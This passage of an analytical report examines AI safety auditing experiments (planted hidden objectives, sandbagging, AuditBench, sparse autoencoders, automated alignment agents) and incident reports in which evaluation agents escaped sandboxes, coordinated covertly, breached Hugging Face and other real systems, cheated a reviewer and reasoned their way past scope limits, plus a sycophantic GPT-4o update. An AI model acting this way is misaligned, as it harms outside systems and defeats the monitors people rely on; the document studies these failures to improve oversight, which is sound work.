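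Better tools seem less able to replace authority. A clearer report would probably not have helped the tester whose boss wanted the defenders to win, because the boss already understood what a bad result would mean. Tools that act automatically are different. Kroll and colleagues quote a safety writer from 1915 who wanted machines designed so that operators could not continue until they had taken the necessary safety step. A release system could likewise block a model's publication until the required tests were complete. Staff would not need the courage to object, but someone with authority would still have to install the block and resist pressure to remove it.

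Large websites already use a rule of this kind. Engineers who keep a service running agree on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate. A target of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If outages use up the budget, new features have to wait. Leaders can often override the rule but must accept a review afterwards. The calculation is simple enough for any company to copy. According to Kroll and colleagues, the rule works because leaders commit to it before they know which launch it will delay. Leaders also have a commercial reason to keep that commitment, since downtime costs the company money. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, Kroll and colleagues think the pressure has to come from outside, for example from regulators.

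## Controlled experiments with evaluation and interpretability tools

Interviews can show that practitioners misread their tools, but not how much more they would have found by reading them correctly. Researchers can measure that in an experiment if they assign the tools and already know the right answer, usually because they planted a fault in the model themselves. When developers use interpretability before a release, nobody knows the right answer in advance. An investigator who finds a planted fault may have succeeded because of the tool, her own skill, or her access to things like the model's internals and training data. To separate these effects, an experiment has to vary one and hold the others constant.

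### An auditing game for four teams

An alignment audit investigates whether a model has unintended goals or behaviours. In 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and others ran one as a game. They gave a language model a hidden objective, a kind of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers), and then trained the model to conceal the objective when people tried to extract it. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

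Three of the four teams succeeded, so people can find an objective that a model has been trained to hide. The result doesn't show why they succeeded, because each team was a single group of people with a single set of resources. Even if the losing team was the only one that could not see the model's internals or training data, lack of access might not explain its failure. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail for some other reason, there was a one in four chance that it would be this team. Its members might also have been less skilled than the others.

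Researchers would need many more teams to separate the effect of skill from that of access. If access raised a team's chance of success from 25% to 75%, they would need roughly 15 teams with access and 15 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The question about complements is whether access helps skilled teams more than unskilled ones. Detecting an effect of the same size there would take about four times as many teams, or around 120. Teams that have learned the answer cannot take part again.

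Marks later said in an online discussion that interpretability had at first looked unusually useful in the game, but that semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning, also did well. He concluded that people could understand training data without interpretability more easily than his team had realised. Search can therefore partly replace interpretability, but only for auditors who have access to the training data.

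Auditors' access to a model may matter more for detecting some behaviours than others. In another 2025 game, run by Jordan Taylor and others, the models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on capability tests. Auditors who could only send prompts and read the answers failed to identify the sandbagging models.

### Fifty-six models and one investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent. Because the agent starts each investigation with no memory of the last, researchers can run it as often as they like. They chose 14 behaviours to plant. One model flatters every user, another invents citations about AI safety, and a third gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally.

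The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, which would have made the game too easy, so the researchers also trained the models not to confess, using two methods. The milder method showed the model only good answers that revealed nothing, while the harsher one also penalised confessions. Combining the fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

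The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. It then submitted ten guesses, and another model checked whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 investigations for each combination of target model and tool, or 896 per tool.

| What the investigator had | Successful investigations |
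|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of three prompting techniques, used by itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and one of the same techniques, with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Chat and summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and a vector that pushes the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three prompting techniques are meant to bypass the model's usual manner as an assistant. Prefilling forces the model to begin its answer with chosen words. User sampling makes it write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Text completion, which reached 58.0%, gives it raw text to continue without any chat format. In the assisted versions, a separate copy of Haiku wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts, ran them all and returned the results.

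Access to text completion alone did not benefit this investigator, but with help in using it, the investigator succeeded in 58% of runs. This resembles the Facebook case, where the same bug reports became useful once they arrived during code review, but here the researchers controlled every condition and counted correct conclusions.

The experiment also provides three of the four values needed for the formal test for complements. Here f(1,0) is the result with text completion but no help, and f(0,1) is the result with help but no text completion. The experiment gives f(0,0) = 35.5, f(1,0) of about 35 and f(1,1) = 58. The value of f(0,1) is unknown because nobody had the second model write 100 prompts for ordinary chat. Text completion adds more with help than without it if f(0,1) is below about 58.5. If f(0,1) were higher, text completion would add nothing even when the investigator used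 it well. That is hard to believe, since text completion with help reached 86.6% on models that had trained on documents and had the milder training against confessing, and continuing a document is close to what those models were trained to do. Text completion and help in using it are therefore very probably complements, but how strongly they interact is unclear because some of the gain may simply come from trying more prompts.

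Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" to mean that a tool can do well in tests of its own output and still not help the investigating agent. One reason they found is that the agent often hardly used the tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it.

A tool could also distract the agent. With the summaries of test conversations, the agent noticed in 41 of 64 runs that a model agreed with users even when they were wrong, compared with 17 for chat alone. But it found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without the summaries. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to follow up ideas from the summaries.

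Sometimes the agent saw the relevant evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the expected test answers. An interpretability tool showed components related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. The summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

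### Telling a weak tool from a missing complement

When an investigator fails to find a planted behaviour, the fault may lie in the tool or in how it was used. Researchers can check which by showing the tool's output to someone who already knows what the behaviour is. If that person sees no clue in the output, a more skilled investigator could not have found one there either. If the clue is plain, the tool was good enough and the investigator missed it for some other reason.

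Sheshadri and colleagues ran a check of roughly this kind while developing their tools. They told a model the true behaviour and asked whether each piece of tool output revealed it or pointed towards the right area. Almost any output looks like a clue in hindsight, so they instructed the model to reject clues that were vague or that an auditor would overlook among many outputs. Some tools produced good evidence by this standard but did not improve the agent's success rate, so the missing complement in those cases was better use of the tool.

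Other results in the same experiment suggest that the tools themselves were weak. The vector that pushes a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it did not have, and the agent then investigated the false confessions. The hardest targets were models that had learned the behaviour from conversations and had the harsher training against confessing. On these, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Having a second model write the prompts helped on easier targets, but the benefit largely disappeared on the hardest ones, which suggests that poor use of the tools was not the main obstacle there.

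A better tool can also raise the success rate without any change in the user. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), researchers trained an add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned, and gave it to AuditBench's standard agent. The agent succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool they tested. This only weakly supports the view that tools are the bottleneck, because Sheshadri and colleagues reported 58.0% for assisted text completion. The add-on got 50 of the 56 models (89%) to describe the planted behaviour at least some of the time. Some of the agent's failures may therefore have come from how it used the add-on, or from correct descriptions appearing too rarely to stand out.

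The tool-to-agent gap is a reason to be careful with new methods that researchers have tested only in isolation. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, briefly train a small part of a model on examples of a suspected behaviour. This reveals whether the model already had the behaviour, even when ordinary tests do not, and the auditor does not need to know what triggers it. But the auditor has to suspect the behaviour first, and AuditBench's agent was bad at working out what to suspect. Kane and colleagues say they have not compared the method with simpler ones in a realistic audit.

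Kane and colleagues also used the method to reveal hidden behaviours that had arisen naturally in openly available models. The auditing games and AuditBench, however, use planted faults, which may be easier to find than faults that arise by accident. The narrow training used to plant them leaves a small, fairly readable trace inside a model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses a similar design to evaluate interpretability tools. It notes that results can vary a lot with how researchers planted the behaviour, and that it is unclear whether a tool's benefit carries over to naturally occurring behaviours.

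### Sparse autoencoders against simpler probes

The clearest evidence for the weak-tool explanation comes from an experiment on sparse autoencoders that involved no investigator. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a model's internal numbers into components that a person can label.

Let x be the list of numbers with which a model represents a piece of text. The autoencoder turns x into another list, z, which may be much longer but in which nearly every entry is zero. It then tries to rebuild x from z, producing an approximation x̂. One common version is trained to minimise

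‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises large or numerous non-zero entries in z. A larger λ makes z sparser. Because each text can use only a few entries, an entry often represents a single idea. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of an entry that responds to the Byzantine Empire in English, French and Spanish.

A linear probe is much simpler. It multiplies each number in x by a weight, adds up the results and flags x if the total exceeds a threshold. Researchers choose the weights using labelled examples, so they must know what they want to detect.

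In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two on the practical task of recognising when a user's prompt has a harmful purpose. They trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts were wrapped in jailbreaks, wordings designed to get past a model's refusals. Some of the harmless ones looked harmful, for example because they asked how many words a dangerous request contained. The main test used datasets and jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

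The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe using one autoencoder component could not fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 components fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but was clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the reconstruction x̂ were significantly worse than those trained on x, which suggests that the autoencoder discarded information the task needed.

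The same team ran both methods on the same model and examples, so neither access nor ordinary differences in skill can explain the result. The team also tried several ways of training autoencoders, which weakens the objection that it had not learned to train them well enough. It reduced its work on autoencoders, citing other negative results as well as its own. On this evidence, a developer that wants to flag harmful prompts has little reason to hire specialists to interpret autoencoder components when a cheap probe does better.

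Marks disputed what the experiment had tested. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce probes that work better on new prompts, because that depends on whether a classifier generalises better when it uses only a few concepts. Neel Nanda, one of the Google DeepMind researchers, replied that many disappointments together had changed his mind. He argued that if the method were as good as people had hoped, it should not be so hard to find tasks where it outperforms other methods.

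Results on probes also conflict. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) reports that autoencoder probes beat ordinary ones when they use each component's highest value in the text. Smith and colleagues also found that the maximum generally worked best, so this choice alone may not explain the disagreement.

Peng and colleagues reconcile the evidence by arguing that autoencoders are weak at detecting known concepts but powerful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. Smith and colleagues had one success of this sort when they used an autoencoder and quickly found that their harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as ending in brackets. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results on that kind of problem with simpler methods.

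AuditBench is a fair test of the discovery claim because the investigator is not told what to look for. Autoencoders gave little benefit there on any type of model, though they did help with individual behaviours. In one of the easiest models to audit, the agent found scepticism of AI regulation in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with the autoencoder. Three other tools succeeded in 14 or 15 runs. A better investigator might get more from the same autoencoder, since in the programming case the agent had a relevant clue and did not follow it. Nobody has yet run that comparison on a large scale. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), also finds it unclear whether current methods for studying a model's internals are adequate for the serious failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

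### Automated alignment researchers

If skilled people are the scarce complement to safety tools, AI might supply the skill. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI could repair ten failures that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and privacy violations.

For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and for each benchmark the score measured how much of the gap to perfection the method closed:

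share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. With three benchmarks, closing 40% of every gap scores 0.4, while closing 90%, 90% and 0% scores zero, so an agent could not score well by fixing only the easy tests. The evaluator also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general capabilities. For each of the ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw.

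For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. At the prices Chen and colleagues give, five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $128 in model fees, and one researcher working for eight hours cost $1,200. The $128 excludes the cost of computing for training and of the people who prepared the benchmarks.

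Chen and colleagues warn that this is not a direct comparison. The agents, unlike the humans, could see a score and try again. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which scored high by luck. If 150 equally good methods each received one noisy score, the highest would on average be too high by about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise. For the best of four, about the number of human ideas per failure, it would be too high by at most about 1 standard deviation. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's capabilities. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to get ahead. The strongest researchers at AI companies, with more time and resources, might also have done better than these volunteers.

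In another part of the experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from an experienced researcher's first idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so the researcher's idea was not a complement to these agents, at least for these tasks. This does not show that human ideas are useless, since every run began with a review of methods that people had published.

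Organisation seemed to affect even the agents' performance. When Chen and colleagues stopped them from reading each other's results on sycophancy, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. There was only one run per condition, so the difference may be due to chance.

People still had to decide what to measure. Agents that optimised a single benchmark found methods that did not carry over to other tests, so somebody had to assemble several good benchmarks. A failure that nobody has noticed has no benchmark for agents to optimise. Automating repairs would therefore reduce the need for staff who devise fixes, but make staff who can discover new failures and build valid tests for them more valuable.

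Someone also has to check the agents' work. A monitor that reviewed the agents after each run found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, but some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cheating cases, so the count could omit forms of cheating that the model does not recognise.

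The danger is greater where no benchmark can show whether a result is right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research lacks such a benchmark, and that automating it could produce systematic errors that both people and agents miss. An organisation that had replaced its skilled staff would then be confident in a model it had failed to make safe. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but Chen and colleagues accept that their findings may not extend to such research.

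### The user's training

The most direct way to test the effect of skill would be to give all participants the same tool and train only a randomly chosen half to use it. A limited search found no 2026 experiment that did this with an evaluation or interpretability tool.

The closest studies vary something other than training. *PatchLens* (2026) compares two interactive tools that teach non-experts how language models work, and tests participants' knowledge only after they have used a tool. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), 18 computer science students answered questions about an interpretability tool's output. Those with more experience of language models tended to do better, but the correlation of 0.30 was not statistically significant. With so few participants, the result is compatible with anything from a slightly negative correlation to one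 of nearly 0.7. Even a clear correlation would not show that training helps, because students who had sought out language models may differ from the rest in other ways.

AuditBench could help here with little extra work. Its main results use one investigator, and the researchers could repeat the experiments with a more capable model and the same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap between unassisted and assisted text completion may shrink. If it did, a skilled user would substitute for a well-designed tool.

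### After the investigator's report

None of these experiments goes beyond detection or repair. An AuditBench investigation counts as a success if any one of ten guesses is right, so a successful list may contain nine wrong ones. A manager who received such a list two weeks before a release would have to decide which guess to believe. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the success rates do not measure how often the agent would flag a sound model. Such false alarms can weaken escalation.

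In the repair experiment, too, nobody had promised the model to a customer or had a reason to explain away a bad score. A program ranked the methods and rejected those that damaged the model's capabilities.

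## Incident reports from AI developers

In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published unusually detailed accounts of real incidents, including which warnings their staff received, how staff interpreted them and how long they took to respond.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through review.

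Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. Safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model. OpenAI also gave some users the new version in a small A/B test to compare reactions, and those users seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style.

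OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but nobody had turned that work into a release test. Giving more authority to the people who ran the existing evaluations would not have closed this gap, because their results looked fine.

The A/B test was also poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests measured the same kind of ratings. Because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, we would expect a model that had learned to please people to do well in the test. A larger test would only have made the misleading result look more certain.

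The testers' doubts reached the people who decided on the release. OpenAI says it weighed them against the good scores and launched because of the positive signals from users, a decision it now considers "the wrong call". It does not say which person or committee decided, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone could have vetoed the launch. Escalation seems to have worked, but OpenAI lacked a rule for what to do when the scores are good and experienced people are uneasy.

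It is hard to judge how much weight that unease deserved at the time. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and that testers complain that something seems slightly off in 90% of the faulty ones. If they also complain about half of the harmless updates, only one complaint in six points to a serious fault. If they complain about only one harmless update in ten, half of the complaints do. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, but its account doesn't include how often testers had been uneasy about the others.

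OpenAI responded quickly after the release. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday its staff could see from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days could expose many people to the faulty model.

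OpenAI then began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. The new evaluations improve the tools, and the commitment gives testers' judgement more weight in launch decisions. Because OpenAI announced both changes together, a better record afterwards would not show which had helped.

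### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. OpenAI intended the agents taking the test to work separately and without internet access. Instead, they communicated with each other, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face. The chronology in OpenAI's technical report of 26 August includes several earlier warnings.

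| Date in 2026 | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unapproved message channel, and saw disallowed internet access | Runs continued |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the ExploitGym evaluation, where agents were using an improvised message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage and a second alert, responders found that an intruder had administrator-level control of a shared internal service | They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
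| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident | The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A third alert came at 12:03 UTC | Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 UTC |

OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. By the next day the agents had regained internet access, and they breached Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not link the breach to its own agents until 20 July, and it disclosed this publicly a day later.

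Staff had therefore seen signs of the problem three times before the breach, about six weeks, two weeks and six days ahead of it. On 27 June, responders traced the alert to the right evaluation and recognised that agents were passing messages. Knowing the source may have reassured them, because agents in a hacking test will do things that look like hacking, and a responder could easily conclude that the alert had an innocent explanation.

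On 5 July, staff took the alert seriously but fixed only part of the problem. They treated it much like an ordinary intrusion, closing the routes the agents had used and reporting the flaw to the software's maker. The leaders of the response did not realise that the agents had built a message board, or why the agents' communication mattered. The repairs did not address the agents' tendency to look for a way out, and the agents found another within about a day of the restart. As with the coding assistant's 14 false reports, the right remedy depended on interpreting the finding correctly.

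OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary that accompanied the technical report, that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. It has promised to define which behaviours staff must escalate, such as attempts to get around restrictions and unauthorised coordination between agents, and how severe each one is. It also plans to specify which teams must take part in a response and who has the authority to pause a run, isolate a system, inform affected outsiders or approve a restart.

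OpenAI's 30-minute rule applies only to the most severe alerts, which page staff at any hour. Responders must pause any activity they cannot clear in that time, and they may end the experiment altogether. OpenAI was building a system to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

The 30-minute rule alone might not have changed the decision on 27 June. The responders had an explanation for the alert, and under time pressure they might have treated "this is the hacking evaluation" as a reason to clear it. A trigger for unauthorised coordination between agents would have been more useful, because it would have required escalation even though staff knew where the activity came from. A clear rule about who can approve a restart might have made somebody ask on 7 July whether anyone understood what the agents had been doing. In August, OpenAI was still developing the triggers and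 some of the tools for stopping runs.

### Gaps in monitoring and rewards for cheating

OpenAI monitored written reasoning in many major training runs and in most of its internal coding agents, but not in the evaluations involved in this incident. The alert of 27 June came from a cybersecurity tool, which could detect unusual network activity but not what the agents were trying to achieve. The agents often stated their aims explicitly in their written reasoning. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope" and then reasoned its way into continuing. A responder who received that sentence with the alert would have needed far less expertise to interpret the alert.

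OpenAI claims that its present monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but staff had used findings from the investigation to improve the monitor's ability to recognise this behaviour, so testing it on the same behaviour shows only how it performs when its designers already know what to look for. OpenAI had the same difficulty when it prepared to redeploy another model internally and tested new monitoring on a small set of situations in which that model had already misbehaved. The monitoring caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be minor, but future misbehaviour may look different.

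A page also has to lead to a decision. If the timing is taken literally, a page slightly more than a day before 11 July would have come after staff had received the warnings of late May, 27 June and 5 July. It would have prevented the breach only if they had responded to it differently than they did to those warnings.

The gap in coverage was partly organisational too, since OpenAI had the software and chose where to run it. Monitoring every research workload can leave a developer with noticeably less computing power for research. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that another new monitoring system, which checks a model's internal computations, needs roughly 20% extra computing power.

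OpenAI's investigation also found that training had rewarded behaviour of this kind. One agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but found a way to copy it and received a high reward. Over a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the breach, agents increasingly probed the systems around them instead of doing the task as intended.

ExploitGym then gave these agents many occasions to look for workarounds. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Staff could have removed many of these occasions by checking beforehand which tasks were solvable, though they would also have had to distinguish impossible tasks from very hard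 ones.

An experiment by Anthropic supports the training explanation more directly. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a model on 80 tasks in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, including some based on the Hugging Face incident, this model was prone to break out of its test environment and attack simulated outside systems. The same model misbehaved less before this training, as did several of Anthropic's public models. This comparison isolates the effect of training much better than a trend within one run does, but another AI model simulated the results of every action, so the behaviour might differ on real systems.

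These explanations are more compatible than they might seem. The rewards help to explain why the agents tried to get out, and the gap in monitoring explains why nobody read their reasoning at the time. Neither fully explains why the run continued after 27 June, when responders had found its source and knew about the messages. There is strong evidence that OpenAI's organisation failed at that point. Better escalation might not have prevented all harm, however, because agents in a separate research workload had also used Hugging Face accounts without permission in May, and stopping ExploitGym would not have changed what the models had learned.

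### The new process in September

OpenAI's new process was tested on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, which summarises OpenAI's report, monitoring detected this about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a human reviewer began investigating three minutes later. The run continued for roughly another two and a half hours. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) adds that the run had failed to stop automatically, which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped. Someone eventually stopped it manually.

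Two and a half hours is five times the limit in the 30-minute rule, but it is unclear whether anyone broke the rule, because it covers only the most severe alerts and these accounts do not give this alert's level. OpenAI later found similar cases that its monitoring had not flagged at the expected severity, and a rule about severe alerts does little if a serious event is rated too low. Some alerts had also led to the wrong conclusion that an agent had failed to reach the outside because it did not get the information it was seeking, even though its requests had left the isolated environment.

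OpenAI still responded much faster in September than in the summer. After the alert of 27 June, it took 22 days to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs. Even on 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop them, during which agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. In September, the monitoring that OpenAI had promised worked within minutes, and most of the delay came afterwards. This fits the chain model, in which better detection achieves little if the next steps are slow. But a single incident can't show how large the improvement is, and the September agent did much less than the ones in July. OpenAI described the September incident as "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones.

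The decision about restarting changed more clearly. In July, OpenAI resumed its evaluations two days after the second alert. In September, it stopped the affected run for good and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and making further attempts to break its own controls. These conditions resemble the fresh test that should follow a remedy. OpenAI does not seem to have tested its July repairs thoroughly in this way.

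OpenAI's reward signal already penalised what the agent did on 20 September, so correct rewards were not enough to prevent it, although they may have made it rarer. A large training run includes so many attempts that even rare behaviour is likely to appear.

*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) concludes that the measures OpenAI took after the Hugging Face breach were insufficient. They were insufficient for containment, since an agent got out again, but the same incident provides some evidence that monitoring improved. Judging the measures as a whole obscures this difference. OpenAI has since added blocking at two independent layers, either of which, the company says, would have prevented this access. The blocking works without a responder, so containment depends less on how staff interpret an alert at the weekend.

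### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking evaluations. An outside partner had built the evaluations, in which Claude had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic had also switched off the usual safeguards against hacking to measure what the models could do, which is normal practice.

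The company has now found four such incidents, the earliest from January 2026. In one, a model published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. In another, a model mistook a real company for its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.

These evaluations needed somebody to check the connection before each run, and a person or program to watch the run and stop it if necessary. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so there was plenty of time to intervene. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

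A safety tool without its complements can therefore be worse than useless. The tool's gain without the practice, f(1,0) − f(0,0), is zero when the practice is a prerequisite. Here it could be negative, because

f(1,0) − f(0,0) = harm that the findings prevent − harm that the test causes.

The chain model leaves out the last term. Nobody can calculate the net effect of these evaluations, since their results may have helped Anthropic design safeguards that prevented far greater harm. But checking the connection before each run would have avoided the damage without making the results less useful, so the check is a simple and very valuable complement. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

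Clearer instructions were another missing complement, because none of the prompts specified which systems Claude was allowed to attack. To test whether this mattered, Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the information they were given. Claude Opus 4.7 continued the attack much less often when the transcript contained signs that the attack was unauthorised. Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, hardly changed its behaviour when Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The benefit of clear instructions may therefore depend on the model.

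In its account of 31 August, Anthropic says it stopped external hacking evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped internal ones. For several weeks it also paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It built a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Partners who test models without safeguards must now commit to verifying isolation before every evaluation, confirming that each task is solvable, defining what is off limits and monitoring runs continuously.

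The same account shows that a company can put a lot of work into organisational complements and still miss the one it needs. In April, three months before the disclosure, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers also switched to safety and security work, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. But Anthropic writes that this effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Extra security staff reduce the risk from a misconfigured test only if someone is responsible for checking such tests.

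Anthropic also had trouble with the automated reviews that look for flaws in its training tasks. In the spring of 2026, the company was producing tasks faster than it could check them, and every flagged task needed a human decision. In April it froze changes for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use and reinstated them only after repairs. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed tasks in training for longer. This is good evidence that people can be the bottleneck, because the tool had found the flaws and the reviewers could have removed them. Anthropic plans to tighten the criteria for dismissing a flag and make the flags more precise. It doesn't say how many flags were wrongly dismissed, so it is impossible to tell how much risk the dismissals added.

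The incidents are also evidence that some of the tools were weak. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe, and the company had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality. Anthropic later ran its new monitors on the transcripts. The monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour, but those that review a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat its situation as a simulation. OpenAI's claim about early paging also relies on monitoring written reasoning, so its success there may not carry over to a model that rationalises its actions.

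### What incident reports leave out

Companies have little reason to write a long report about an alert that staff handled well. Suppose one developer receives 1,000 serious alerts a year and mishandles ten, while another receives 20 and also mishandles ten. If three of the mishandled alerts at each company lead to public incidents, each will publish three similar reports about ignored warnings, although the first company handled 99% of its alerts correctly and the second handled half. Readers also cannot tell from these reports how much a better escalation route would have helped either company.

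Undiscovered incidents are also missing from these reports. According to Mediafax, OpenAI discovered only on 11 August that one of its agents had gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health-services portal on 18 June. Anthropic began looking for its own incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one. Its first scan covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed the January incident. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious as these four, but searches that large must rely on automated filters, which can make mistakes.

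Hindsight makes the important warnings look more obvious than they were. The table of events at OpenAI includes the alert of 27 June because of what followed. A responder that day would have seen it among other alerts, some of them probably from agents doing what the hacking evaluation required. If only one such alert in 200 came from agents escaping their limits, stopping every run that triggered one would interrupt 199 legitimate runs for each dangerous one. That could still be worthwhile, since a breach does far more harm than a delayed test, but the decision to continue would look less careless. To judge that decision fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts staff had seen and what those alerts had led to.

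Developers can also misread an incident soon after it happens. In July, Anthropic described its cases as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. Someone who read only that account would have blamed the test set-up for nearly all of what happened. After closer study, Anthropic concluded that Claude had tended to explain away good evidence that the targets were real, and had pursued its task recklessly. Anthropic now thinks it relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

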